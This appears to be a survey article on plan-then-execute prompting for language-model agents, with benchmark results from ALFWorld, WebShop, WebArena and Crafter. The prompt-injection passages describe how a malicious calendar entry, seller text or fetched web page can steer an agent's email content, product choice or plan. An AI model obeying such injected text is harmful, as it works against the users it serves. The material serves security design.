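# Plan-then-execute prompting for language-model agents: subtasks, state checks and failures

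## Language-model agents and the two worlds they are tested in

In plan-then-execute prompting, a language model carries out a long task by splitting the goal into ordered subtasks, working through them one at a time, and checking along the way whether the state of the world matches the plan. If the goal is a clean lettuce on the dining table, the plan might be to find a lettuce, wash it at the sink, and carry it to the table. The aim is for a model with a written plan to lose track of the task less often than one that chooses each action as it goes. Much of the evidence comes from two simulated worlds, a household (ALFWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). Agents in these worlds overlook objects, search with the wrong terms or filters, and buy too soon.

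### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model reads an observation and writes an action, and the program carries out that action in an environment, which returns the next observation. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. At step *t*, the model chooses an action *a*ₜ based on its context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which is everything it has seen and done so far. Plain prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so anything the model finds out during an attempt has to be kept in the context.

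An agent usually observes only part of the world's state. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, treat agent tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for this situation. In this formalism, the world has a complete state, actions change that state, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. For example, a closed drawer with a mug inside looks the same as an empty one, although the two are different states.

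The scaffold is everything around the model, namely the prompts and the ordinary code that determines what the model is asked, when, and what happens to its answers. The smallest scaffold has a prompt that explains the task and the permitted actions, and a few lines of code that extract the action from the model's reply. A designer can add a planner (a separate model call that writes a plan), an executor (a loop that carries out one subtask at a time), or state checks (code that tests the state of the world between subtasks). An agent's success rate and failures therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold.

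### ReAct, the usual baseline

Most comparisons start from ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a method with a very thin scaffold. ReAct shows a model with fixed weights one or two worked examples and lets it write sentences as well as take actions. The model's choices therefore come from *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions the environment accepts and *L* is the space of language. A sentence from *L* is called a "thought". It only adds to the context the model reads before its next move, without changing the environment or producing a new observation.

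The WebShop prompt includes a human-written example with a request for a three-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin, priced under 50 dollars.

| Step | What the model should output | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action: search for "3 ounce bright citrus deodorant sensitive skin" | A page of results, headed by a citrus deodorant at $10.99 |
| 2 | Thought: two of these products fit the scent and the price; look at the top one | Nothing new |
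| 3 | Action: open the top product | Its page, with a choice of scents and sizes |
| 4 | Thought: the page offers bright citrus and three ounces, so it seems good to buy | Nothing new |
| 5 | Actions: click the scent, then the size | A confirmation of each click |
| 6 | Action: click "Buy Now" | The attempt ends |

Removing steps 2 and 4 gives the comparison condition, called Act. The thought in step 4 is the only check between opening the page and paying, and the model writes it itself. Such thoughts can be imprecise even when a human writes them. In step 2, one of the two products described as bright citrus has "Ginger Fresh" in its title, and the scaffold has no way to detect a mismatch like this.

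ReAct has no separate planner. In long tasks, the model determines when to write a thought, which may contain a plan, a note that a subgoal is complete, or a guess about where an object is. Any such plan is only text in the context. No code stores it separately or enforces it, so the model may or may not follow it.

### ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a set of household tasks for simulated robots into text games. Each game opens with a list of the furniture in a room and a single goal of one of six types.

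| Task type | Example of a goal | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put a plate on the coffee table | 24 |
| Examine in light | examine a book under the lamp | 18 |
| Clean and place | clean a knife and put it in the drawer | 31 |
| Heat and place | heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 23 |
| Cool and place | put a cool tomato on the countertop | 21 |
| Pick two and place | put two pencils in the drawer | 17 |

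The literature calls these 134 games "unseen" because their rooms do not appear in the 3,553 training games. Another 140 "seen" games use the training rooms with the objects rearranged. Each unseen game accounts for about 0.75 percentage points of the unseen success rate, so small differences between methods mean little.

The agent uses short commands to go to a piece of furniture, open or close it, take or put down an object, switch on a lamp, and heat, cool or clean what it is carrying. Cleaning a lettuce at the sink is a single command. When a command fails, the game returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason. Shridhar and colleagues stopped each training game after 50 steps, and test runs usually keep that limit. A game may contain more than 50 places to look, so the agent can run out of steps before it has searched them all.

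Finding objects is the hard part. The opening text names the furniture but not its contents, and many objects are in closed fridges, drawers and cabinets, so the agent has to go to each container and open it to learn what it holds. Yao and colleagues included a demonstration of the lettuce task in their ALFWorld prompts. The kitchen has thirteen cabinets, a fridge, a microwave and much else. The demonstrator tries the fridge first, finds it closed, opens it, and sees a cup, an egg and two potatoes. The lettuce turns out to be on the dining table, and the demonstrator still has to take it to the sink and bring it back. An agent planning from the opening text alone could get the order of the subtasks right, but it would have to guess where the lettuce was.

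Results for ALFWorld normally give only the success rate, which doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes three attempts to put a cooled mug on a countertop, all of which scored zero. In one, the agent reached the kitchen, picked up the mug and approached the fridge. In the others, it took a wrong object or wandered about.

### WebShop

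Shunyu Yao was first author on both ReAct and *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022). WebShop is a simulated shopping website with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 shopping requests for it, 500 of which serve as the test set. Each request describes one or more attributes of the product, usually some options such as colour or size, and a price limit.

On the search page, the agent types a query, and a keyword search engine returns the 50 best matches, ten to a page. On every other page, it clicks on a product, an option, a description or a back button. Here too the agent sees only part of the world, since a results page shows little more than titles and prices, and the agent has to open other pages to see the details. Clicking "Buy" ends the attempt. The agent cannot review a basket or return the goods, so the purchase is a commit action, one that it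 cannot take back within the task.

WebShop gives partial credit. The score *r* for a purchase lies between 0 and 1:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes met} + \text{options met} + \text{price met}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The numerator is the number of requested attributes the product has, plus the number of requested options the agent selected, plus 1 if the price is within the limit. The denominator is the number of requirements. The factor in front, *r*_type, is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. It lowers the score when the agent buys the wrong kind of product, such as butter instead of a plant-based meat that shares its attributes.

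One request from the paper asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rainy weather, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The scoring program records this as two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price, four requirements in all. If an agent finds a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker at 75 dollars and clicks "Buy" without selecting the colour, and *r*_type is 1, the score is (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If the shoe cost 95 dollars, the score would be 0.5.

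Papers report both a task score, which is the average of *r* times 100, and a success rate, which is the share of requests with *r* exactly 1. An agent that forgets the colour every time could earn a task score of 75 and a success rate of zero. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Yao and colleagues trained their best imitation-learning agent further with reinforcement learning, its task score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 but its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. A program that pastes the request into the search box and buys the top result, with no options selected, gets a task score of 45.6 and succeeds on 9.6% of requests. Since an attempt without a purchase earns nothing, the task score rewards buying something plausible, which makes the success rate the better guide to reliability.

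The scoring is strict, though, because the program looks for exact words, so a product described as "easy carry" does not count as "lightweight". When the WebShop team re-scored 100 purchases by expert human shoppers and allowed for synonyms, the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. By the official count, those experts succeed on only 59.6% of the test requests, which makes 59.6% a more natural benchmark for an agent than 100%.

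### Results in 2022 and 2026

The 2022 results for ReAct used Google's PaLM-540B. Across six sets of prompts, ReAct solved an average of 57% of the unseen ALFWorld games, with a range of 48% to 71%. Act, which omits the thoughts, solved 45% in its best trial, fewer than ReAct solved in its worst. The content of the thoughts also mattered. Yao and colleagues tested a version whose thoughts could only restate the goal and the current subgoal. It solved 53% in its best trial and often misjudged when a subgoal was complete.

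Four years later, *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ReAct with Qwen3.8-Max, a recent model from Alibaba. It also tested two methods that allow up to ten attempts at each task. In Reflexion, the model writes a comment on its failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The other method, vSFT, uses a second network to convert such comments into small changes to the model's weights.

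| Agent | ALFWorld, unseen: success | WebShop: task score | WebShop: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, PaLM-540B (2022) | 45% (best trial) | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| ReAct, PaLM-540B (2022) | 71% (best trial) | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| ReAct, Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 82.1% | 53.7 | 36.6% |
| Reflexion, Qwen3.8-Max, up to ten attempts (2026) | 99.3% | 79.2 | 59.8% |
| vSFT, best version, Qwen3-4B, up to ten attempts (2026) | 100% | 83.6 | 62.0% |
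| Human experts (2022) | – | 82.1 | 59.6% |

With retries, agents have completed ALFWorld and matched the human experts on WebShop. But a retry in these tests means that the agent learns it has failed and starts again with the purchase undone, which real shoppers can't do. On a single attempt, Qwen3.8-Max still fails 24 of the 134 household games, including 10 of the 18 that involve a lamp.

The single-attempt WebShop figure is odd because a much stronger model does slightly worse than PaLM did in 2022. The comparison is loose, since two teams ran the tests four years apart, probably with different prompts and settings. Even so, limited general ability does not seem to explain the low figure. Liu and colleagues report that a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeds on 11.3% of WebShop requests under ReAct prompting and on 60.9% after one form of reinforcement learning in the shop. On ALFWorld,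 the same model goes from 12.8% to 86.1% after a different form of reinforcement learning. Practice in these worlds, with their wording and scoring, appears to help a great deal, and a prompted agent has none beyond the examples in its prompt.

### Why these two worlds, and what they omit

ALFWorld and WebShop are often used together partly because they are convenient. Both consist of text and score attempts automatically, and training in the text version of ALFWorld ran about seven times faster than training with the simulated robot. ReAct used both, so later methods can compare their scores with its results. The two also present usefully different problems. In ALFWorld's household, objects have exact names, but the agent doesn't know where they are. In WebShop, the agent can read a product's text once it opens the right pages, but sellers and customers describe the same thing in different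 words.

Neither world contains live web pages, real money or other people. WebShop is a fixed copy of a catalogue. Its makers also tested their agents on the live Amazon site, where the imitation-learning agent succeeded on 27% of 100 requests, close to its rate in the simulation, but their test program did not send clicks on "Buy" to Amazon. In both worlds, agents cannot ask the user what "puffy soles" means, and prices do not change during a task.

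Nothing in ALFWorld or WebShop changes unless the agent changes it, so a drawer that was empty at step 5 is still empty at step 40 if the agent has put nothing in it. A plan there can be wrong about things the planner did not know at the start, or about the effects of the agent's own actions, but it cannot become outdated because of outside events. Success in these worlds is therefore weak evidence that plans would work in environments that change on their own.

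## What a plan is and when it is written

A language-model agent's plan is an explicit list or program of subtasks that a model writes before the agent carries them out. A subtask is a part of the goal with its own end condition. For example, "find a lettuce" ends when the agent has a lettuce in view. The scaffold keeps the plan and either gives the executor one subtask at a time or copies the whole plan into the executor's prompt at every step.

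A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, can contain the same words as a plan. But as with ReAct's thoughts, nothing in the scaffold makes the model follow them at later steps. The difference is one of degree, because a plan in a prompt is also only text, and executors sometimes depart from it.

Classical planning, an older branch of AI, defines "plan" more strictly. A designer writes a formal model of the world that lists what each action requires and what it changes. For example, washing a lettuce might require the agent to be holding it at a sink, and would make the lettuce clean. A plan is then a sequence of actions that provably leads from the starting state to the goal within that model. Language-model plans usually have no such model or proof. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) note in *ADaPT* that they use "planning" in the everyday sense, and give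 the example of making a lasagna: cook the pasta, prepare the sauce, layer the ingredients, bake. These steps look right, but the only way to find out whether they work is to carry them out.

### From one prompt to two models

Plan-then-execute prompting began as a change to one sentence in a prompt. In 2023, a common way to get better answers from a model was to add "Let's think step by step" to the question. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined GPT-3's answers to 100 arithmetic problems prompted this way and found 46 wrong. They attributed 27 errors to misunderstanding, 12 to a missing step and 7 to faulty calculation. To reduce the missing steps, they replaced the sentence with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out.

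Asking for a plan raised average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer prompt, which also told the model to extract the variables and calculate intermediate results, reached 76.7%, so the request for a plan accounts for less than half of the total gain. The model wrote the plan and the solution in a single response, and since an arithmetic problem contains everything needed to solve it, no later observation could invalidate the plan.

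Agents make new observations as they work, and many designs now use separate model calls for planning and acting. In *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the planner and the executor are separately trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. When asked to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps: go to the "Contributors" section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor reads the web page's code and turns each step into clicks and typing.

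Erdogan and colleagues tested combinations of planners and executors on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on sites that include a shop, a forum and a map.

| Planner | Success, untrained executor | Success, trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.97% |
| Untrained, plans once | 14.21% | 23.63% |
| Trained, plans once | 29.63% | 43.63% |
| Trained, replans after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |

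Adding written-out reasoning to both models brought the best result to 57.58%. As the second row of the table shows, an untrained planner helped a weak executor a little but cut the success of a trained one by more than a third. Erdogan and colleagues attribute the drop to plans that don't fit the particular websites and confuse the executor. A plan can therefore be worse than no plan, at least for a trained executor.

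### Fixed, partly fixed and revisable plans

Planning methods differ in what may change once the agent starts to act. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) formalise three cases in *AdaPlanner*. Let *g* be the goal, *o*₁ the first observation, and *c*ₜ the agent's context at step *t*. In all three, the planner first writes a plan *P*₀ = (*a*₁, …, *a*_T) from *g* and *o*₁ alone.

| Case | Term in *AdaPlanner* | Plan at step *t* | Action at step *t* |
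|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Open-loop | *P*₀ | The *t*-th action of *P*₀ |
| Partly fixed | Implicit closed-loop | *P*₀ | Chosen from *g*, *c*ₜ and *P*₀ |
| Revisable | Explicit closed-loop | *P*ₜ, written from *g*, *c*ₜ and *P*ₜ₋₁ | The next action of *P*ₜ |

The lettuce task from ReAct's prompts shows the difference. Suppose the planner guesses that the lettuce is in the fridge and writes seven actions: go to the fridge, open it, take the lettuce, go to the sink, clean the lettuce, go to the dining table, and put the lettuce down. But the lettuce is already on the dining table, unwashed.

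| Step | Fixed plan | Partly fixed plan | Revisable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the fridge | Go to the fridge | Go to the fridge |
| 2 | Open it: no lettuce | Open it: no lettuce | Open it: no lettuce; the planner writes a new plan |
| 3 | Take the lettuce: "Nothing happens" | Go to the dining table instead | Go to the dining table |
| 4 | Go to the sink | Take the lettuce | Take the lettuce |
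| 5 | Clean the lettuce: "Nothing happens" | Go to the sink | Go to the sink |
| 6 | Go to the dining table | Clean the lettuce | Clean the lettuce |
| 7 | Put the lettuce down: "Nothing happens" | Go to the dining table; the plan runs out | Go to the dining table |
| 8 | – | – | Put the lettuce down: success |

With the fixed plan, the agent ends up beside the lettuce, holding nothing. With the partly fixed plan, it replaces one action after another, but *P*₀ has room for only seven actions and the detour needs eight. This is a literal reading of the formalism. Real scaffolds are more flexible because they usually plan in subtasks. An executor with the subtask "find a lettuce" can look in several places before it moves on, though it still cannot add a subtask that the planner left out.

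Published methods don't always fit these cases neatly. Sun and colleagues class ReAct as partly fixed, although it has no separate plan. Their own method, AdaPlanner, has a revisable plan and rewrites it only when a check in the code fails.

### The argument for planning first

One premise of the argument is that a planner can consider the whole goal before the context fills with other text. An agent that picks each action as it goes has to track the goal, its progress and the details of the current page in one growing context, and it can lose track of a requirement.

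*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested planning on 158 web tasks that agents without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts (five models, five tries each). The tasks came from WebArena, the larger benchmark behind WebArena-Lite. With planning, agents solved 45 of the tasks at least once. Some of these successes are probably luck. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a task fails 25 times in a row about 60% of the time, and the planning agents made nearly 200 attempts at each task across all the set-ups.

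Luck is unlikely to explain all of the results, though. In each set-up, agents succeeded in 30% to 85% of their five runs on the tasks they solved at least once. If those successes were rare flukes, the rate would be little more than 20%. However, the executors given a ready-made plan ran without randomness, which also makes repeated success more likely. No set-up solved more than 10.7% of the hard tasks, so planning seems to have helped with only a small share of them.

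Planning ahead also reduces the number of model calls when the plan is fixed, but this advantage mostly disappears once the agent can respond to what it sees. A program can carry out the seven actions of the lettuce plan after a single call, while ReAct needs at least seven. If a model carries out the plan and chooses each action, the total is eight calls. If the planner also rewrites the plan after every action, as in Plan-and-Act, the total is about fourteen.

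Another advantage is that a person can read the plan. Someone who sees "buy the first result" in a shopping plan can object before the agent spends any money. People can also write plans for the agent. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to play Crafter, a simple survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent never finished the game alone, but it did after about 20 attempts when a person supplied the plans. These advantages depend on the agent following the plan.

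The last premise is that fixing a plan early can limit prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant whose user wants to send today's schedule to his boss. Before reading anything, the assistant fixes a plan of two tool calls: read today's calendar, then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email contains. The plan also doesn't protect against malicious text in the user's own request.

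*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure design, makes the same case, describing the control flow as "locked in" before the agent reads outside data. This protection lasts only while the plan stays fixed, because a planner that rewrites its plan after reading a page has that page's text in its input. The protection is also weaker for a shopping agent than for the email assistant. If the plan is to search, open the best match and buy it, a seller's text can influence which product the agent picks as the best match without changing the plan.

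### The objection: a plan comes before the facts

The planner writes *P*₀ at the start, when the agent has the least information about its task because it has not yet opened a drawer or seen a search result. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a ten-step plan to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar room. The planner has to assume where the mug is, and if the assumption is wrong, the errors carry over into every later step. Erdogan and colleagues describe a keyword search that returns nothing, after which an executor may keep following a plan that no longer makes sense.

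A planner can avoid false assumptions by writing vague steps such as "Find a mug", which is correct wherever the mug is. But such a step leaves the search, the hard part of most household tasks, entirely to the executor. Paglieri and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which more detailed plans give more guidance but go out of date sooner.

Revising the plan answers the objection more directly, but it weakens the case for planning first, because the savings in model calls and the protection against injected text both come from keeping the plan fixed.

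### ReAct against a plan written once

Prasad and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two positions in 2023, while studying a method that splits a subtask only after the executor has failed at it. They compared ReAct with an agent called Plan-and-Execute, whose planner writes one detailed plan and passes the subtasks to the executor. Both agents used GPT-3.5 and the same ReAct-style executor. To keep the comparison fair, ReAct was given three times its usual number of steps. In the household tasks, for example, it had 60 steps, while Plan-and-Execute had up to 20 for each subtask. The plan was partly fixed, since the executor could respond to what it saw.

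The ADaPT paper tests agents on ALFWorld, 100 requests from WebShop, and TextCraft, a text game it introduces in which the agent makes Minecraft items from ingredients.

| World | Tasks | ReAct | Plan written once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| WebShop | 100 | 32% | 17% |
| TextCraft | 200 | 19% | 27% |

In the household games, ReAct and Plan-and-Execute each solved 58, and no task type differed by more than two games. When Prasad and colleagues gave the executor better examples, matched to the type of task, ReAct solved 56.7% of the games and Plan-and-Execute 63.4%, a lead of nine games. Even that lead is uncertain, because planning raised the number of heating tasks solved from 11 to 17 but lowered the number of cooling tasks from 17 to 11. Heating a mug and cooling a mug need the same kind of plan, so at least one of those changes is probably due more to chance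 or to details of the prompts than to planning.

On WebShop, the agent that wrote a plan first succeeded on 17% of 100 requests, compared with 32% for ReAct (29% in the paper's appendix). It also did worse than a simple agent that typed the request into the search box and bought the first available product, which succeeded on 24% of the same requests. A similar program succeeded on only 9.6% of WebShop's full test set, so these 100 requests may be easier, or this version may also have selected product options. Prasad and colleagues note that their agents often bought nothing after an earlier subtask had failed, and a request can't succeed without a purchase.

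The signs most likely differ because the planner can know more at the start of some tasks than others. TextCraft's opening text lists every recipe the agent needs, along with a few irrelevant ones. A planner that needs six planks and sees a recipe that yields four can work out immediately that it must use the recipe twice, and nothing it finds later will change that.

WebShop is close to the opposite. The planner has the request but not the search results or product pages, and the plan's success depends on them. ALFWorld lies in between, since the planner can infer the order of the subtasks from the goal but not the location of the object. It could reduce this problem by listing alternatives, such as looking on the countertop or else in the cabinet.

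This explanation fits the results, but it rests on only three worlds, and the experiments in them also used different versions of GPT-3.5. The shop gap is about two and a half standard errors (two with the appendix's figure), and the TextCraft gap is just under two. A cleaner experiment would use one world and vary how much the opening text reveals, for instance by telling the planner where the lettuce is. The models are also old, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would achieve. A better model would still lack information at the start, however, because that is a property of the task.

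### How often to replan

If an early plan goes wrong because of missing information, the agent could plan again whenever it learns something. In Plan-and-Act, replanning after every action raised success by about ten points over planning once, though that comparison also includes extra training on examples of replanning. Erdogan and colleagues did not test any frequency in between. They call replanning after every action inefficient and suggest that the executor might decide when a new plan is needed.

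Paglieri and colleagues made frequency the main subject of their study. Their starting point is a comparison of benefit and cost. Let *V*(*c*ₜ, *p*) be the reward the agent can expect from step *t* onwards if it follows plan *p*. A new plan is worth writing when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c_t, p_{\text{old}})\right] > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

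The left side of the formula is the expected improvement from replacing the old plan. The right side contains the drawbacks of replacing it: the text the model has to write, the time it takes, and the harm done when an agent keeps changing direction. The formula describes what a well-trained agent's decisions should approximate, though no agent in the study calculates these quantities.

They prompted Llama-3.3-70B to plan never, at every step, or at every *k*-th step, with *k* set to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Between plans, the model saw its latest plan and chose one action at a time. They ran each version 100 times in Crafter and 100 times in a game where the agent searches a network for a target but sees only the part nearby. These are the Crafter results, with the reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

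| Agent in Crafter | Reward | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70B model, never plans | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B model, plans every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B model, plans at every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Trained 8B model, never plans | 0.298 | 878 |
| Trained 8B model, decides when to plan | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning every four steps gave the 70B model about 10% more reward than never planning, but took about twenty times as much text. Planning at every step more than tripled the text again and lost most of the gain in reward. The network game may show why, since agents that planned at every step doubled back more than any others, apparently because each new plan changed where they were going. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot.

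Paglieri and colleagues report that planning at an intermediate frequency, which they call a "Goldilocks" zone, works best across models and games, but the results in their appendix are less uniform. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game with no plan or with a plan every 16 steps, which nearly always meant a single plan at the beginning. Llama 3.1 8B got much worse at Crafter as it planned more often. The best frequency seems to depend on both the model and the task, so planning every four steps won't necessarily work best elsewhere.

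Agents prompted to plan only when necessary mostly planned always or never. The 8B model in the last row of the table learned when to plan by training first on 1,024 recorded games and then with reinforcement learning. It slightly outscored the 70B model with 85% less text. A version trained with reinforcement learning but without the recorded games scored lower when it could plan (0.210) than when it could not (0.274). A second model acting as judge found that even the successful version completed only 20% of its plans within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as a monster appearing.

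Crafter also provides limited evidence about other environments, because its plans go out of date through outside events such as monster attacks and hunger. ALFWorld and WebShop have no such events, so an agent there has reason to replan only when it learns something new, and replanning at fixed intervals is a poor match for when that happens.

Zambrano and colleagues used the same model to compare writing a step-by-step plan once with writing a new plan at every step, and found mixed results on web tasks.

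| Model | Plan written once: tasks solved at least once | Success on repeat | New plan at every step: tasks solved at least once | Success on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 of 158 | 42% | 8 of 158 | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 4 of 158 | 85% | 8 of 158 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 158 | 53% | 15 of 158 | 39% |

"Success on repeat" is the share of the five runs that succeeded, counting only tasks the agent solved at least once. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that fixed plans are more consistent, which is true for two of the three models. But multiplying the two measures gives the overall success rate, which is equal for GPT-4.1-mini and slightly higher with constant replanning for the other two. The replanning agent also wrote its plan and chose its action in a single call, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how often it planned. Its records show it looping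 and marking subtasks complete too early.

### The plan step in coding agents

Several coding agents have a separate planning mode, where the agent gathers information before it writes the plan. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, plan mode lets the agent read a codebase but blocks edits until the user approves a plan, according to the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. The system also logs the plan, its revisions and the name of whoever accepted it, according to Anthropic course material. Snowflake's plan mode is similar. The agent can search files and ask questions but cannot change anything until the user has reviewed the plan, according to *Agent mode and Plan mode*.

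A plan can be very simple. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a programmer's look inside the tool, found that the plan was an ordinary text file with no special structure. The agent still had its editing tools during planning, and the only safeguard the programmer found against using them was repeated instructions in the prompt. Anthropic's documentation now describes a block on using them, so the company may have tightened the mechanism since.

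The plan step is optional in these products. Snowflake's agent starts work immediately by default, and Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans normally begin in a mode where Claude acts without asking while safety checks run in the background.

Exploring before planning answers much of the objection that a plan is written before the agent knows the facts. It works for code because reading a file changes nothing and takes little time. A shopping agent could do the same, since searching and opening product pages don't commit it to anything. Exploring has a bigger drawback in ALFWorld, where every drawer the agent opens uses up one of its 50 steps.

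An agent that reads outside content before it plans loses some of the security of planning first. Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, the documentation for another coding agent, says the agent may fetch web content while it plans. A malicious page can then influence the plan itself, and the person who approves the plan becomes the main safeguard.

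## How finely a task is split

The designer of a planner has to decide how large each subtask should be. "Put a clean mug on the desk" could be one subtask, three (find the mug, clean it, put it down), or dozens, including one for every drawer the agent might open.

A subtask ends when its own condition is met, so "find and take a mug" can take two steps or thirty. An action is a single command, such as "open drawer 2", and ends once the game replies, even if the drawer is empty. A skill is a procedure the agent can reuse in many subtasks. For example, the agent can heat a mug, an egg or a potato the same way, by checking that it is holding the object, going to the microwave and heating it.

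Prasad and colleagues gave their ALFWorld executor worked examples of taking, putting down, cleaning, heating and cooling an object, and of examining one under a lamp. They gave it no example of finding an object, so they left the planner to break the search into smaller steps.

### The cost of large and small subtasks

An executor given a large subtask has to do several things in one growing context. In ALFWorld's "pick two" games, the agent has to find, carry and put down two objects, one after the other. ReAct with GPT-3.5 solved only 2 of 17 games. Prasad and colleagues show a ReAct trajectory in which the model set sensible milestones in its thoughts but went for the wrong object after a long series of actions.

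Small subtasks are easier to carry out, but they need details the planner may not have yet, such as which cabinet the mug is in. Every extra subtask also adds work. For a system that hands out subtasks in parallel, *APWA* (2026) estimates that a model needs several seconds to describe one subtask in words. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same trade-off for robots, where coarse goals overwhelm the low-level controller and very fine ones add coordination work.

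The right subtask size also depends on the executor, since one model can do in one step what another needs several subtasks to do. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats the best size as an open question, suggests it may grow with model size, and describes current practice as rules of thumb. Some designers write the subtasks themselves. According to a survey, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), this lets them add checks for the model's known weaknesses, but a fixed list can't adapt to each new input.

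### ADaPT: split only after a failure

ADaPT, the method Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the executor's failures to determine the size. It gives the executor the whole task first and calls the planner only if the executor fails. For a task *T* at depth *k*, starting from *k* = 1:

$$\text{ADaPT}(T,k)=\begin{cases}\text{failure} & \text{if } k>d_{\max}\\[2pt] \text{success} & \text{if the executor completes } T\\[2pt] \text{logic}\big(\text{ADaPT}(T_1,k+1),\dots,\text{ADaPT}(T_n,k+1)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

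The planner usually splits a task into three to five subtasks, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and writes the logic that joins them. "And" means that every subtask must succeed, in order. "Or" means that one success is enough, so the agent tries the next alternative only if the last one failed. Each subtask then goes through the same procedure one level down, until the depth passes the limit *d*_max. The executor's own output determines whether its attempt counts as a success.

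Here is how a run might go for the clean mug task if the depth limit is 3 and the mug is in a cabinet. It uses the splits in the planner's prompt.

| Call | Depth | Task given to the executor | Result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Put a clean mug on the desk | Failed | The planner writes: find and take a mug And clean it And put it on the desk |
| 2 | 2 | Find and take a mug | Failed | The planner writes: from the desk Or the cabinet Or the countertop Or the drawer |
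| 3 | 3 | Find and take a mug from the desk | Failed | Try the next alternative |
| 4 | 3 | Find and take a mug from the cabinet | Completed | Skip the countertop and the drawer |
| 5 | 2 | Clean the mug at the sink | Completed | Go on |
| 6 | 2 | Put the clean mug on the desk | Completed | The whole task succeeds |

The planner never split the cleaning, because the executor could do it. If the executor hadn't found the mug in any of the four places, the search would have failed, and so would the whole task. Splitting the search further, into cabinet 1, cabinet 2 and so on, might have helped the executor find the mug, but that split would have been at depth 4.

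Splitting a task late can also give the planner information it lacked at the start. In WebShop, the first plan is to search, narrow down the results and buy. If the narrowing fails, the planner receives the results page and can name particular products to check in detail, joined by Or, with a new search as the last alternative. This partly answers the objection that plans are made before the relevant facts are known. In ALFWorld the planner gains less, because its prompt contains only the list of furniture and the goal, not what the executor found.

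### What ADaPT achieved in 2023

All agents in the main comparison used GPT-3.5. "Retry" runs ReAct three times (four in TextCraft) and counts the best attempt. Reflexion also makes several attempts, with a written comment on each failure.

| Method | ALFWorld, 134 games | WebShop, 100 requests | TextCraft, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one long attempt | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Retry | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
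| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35% | – |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

In ALFWorld, ADaPT solved 19 more games than Reflexion. Eight of those were "pick two" games, where ADaPT solved 9 of 17 and Reflexion solved 1. ADaPT had no advantage in the heating and lamp games. With better examples for the executor, matched to the type of task, ADaPT solved 79.8% of games and Reflexion solved 67.2%.

ADaPT probably benefited from being able to take more steps. Each executor call in ALFWorld had a limit of 20 steps, so the six calls in the mug example could use 120, while ReAct had 60 and the three retries had 60 in total. Prasad and colleagues describe the number of calls in the retry condition as comparable to ADaPT's, but that can't be true of a run like this one.

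The planner's prompt also contained worked examples of how to split five of the six task types, and one of how to split the search. For most games, the model therefore only had to copy a pattern and change the name of the object. The prompt had no example for "pick two", so the gain on that task type is the experiment's best evidence that the model could split an unfamiliar task by itself, although there were only 17 such games.

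ADaPT's lead over Reflexion on WebShop is less certain. The difference is nine requests out of 100, or about 1.3 standard errors, and the Reflexion figure comes from another team's paper. ADaPT's task score of 60.0 was below Reflexion's 64.2 and barely above the 58.3 of a program that buys the first available product. Attempts that ended without a purchase partly explain the low score.

### TextCraft and the effect of depth

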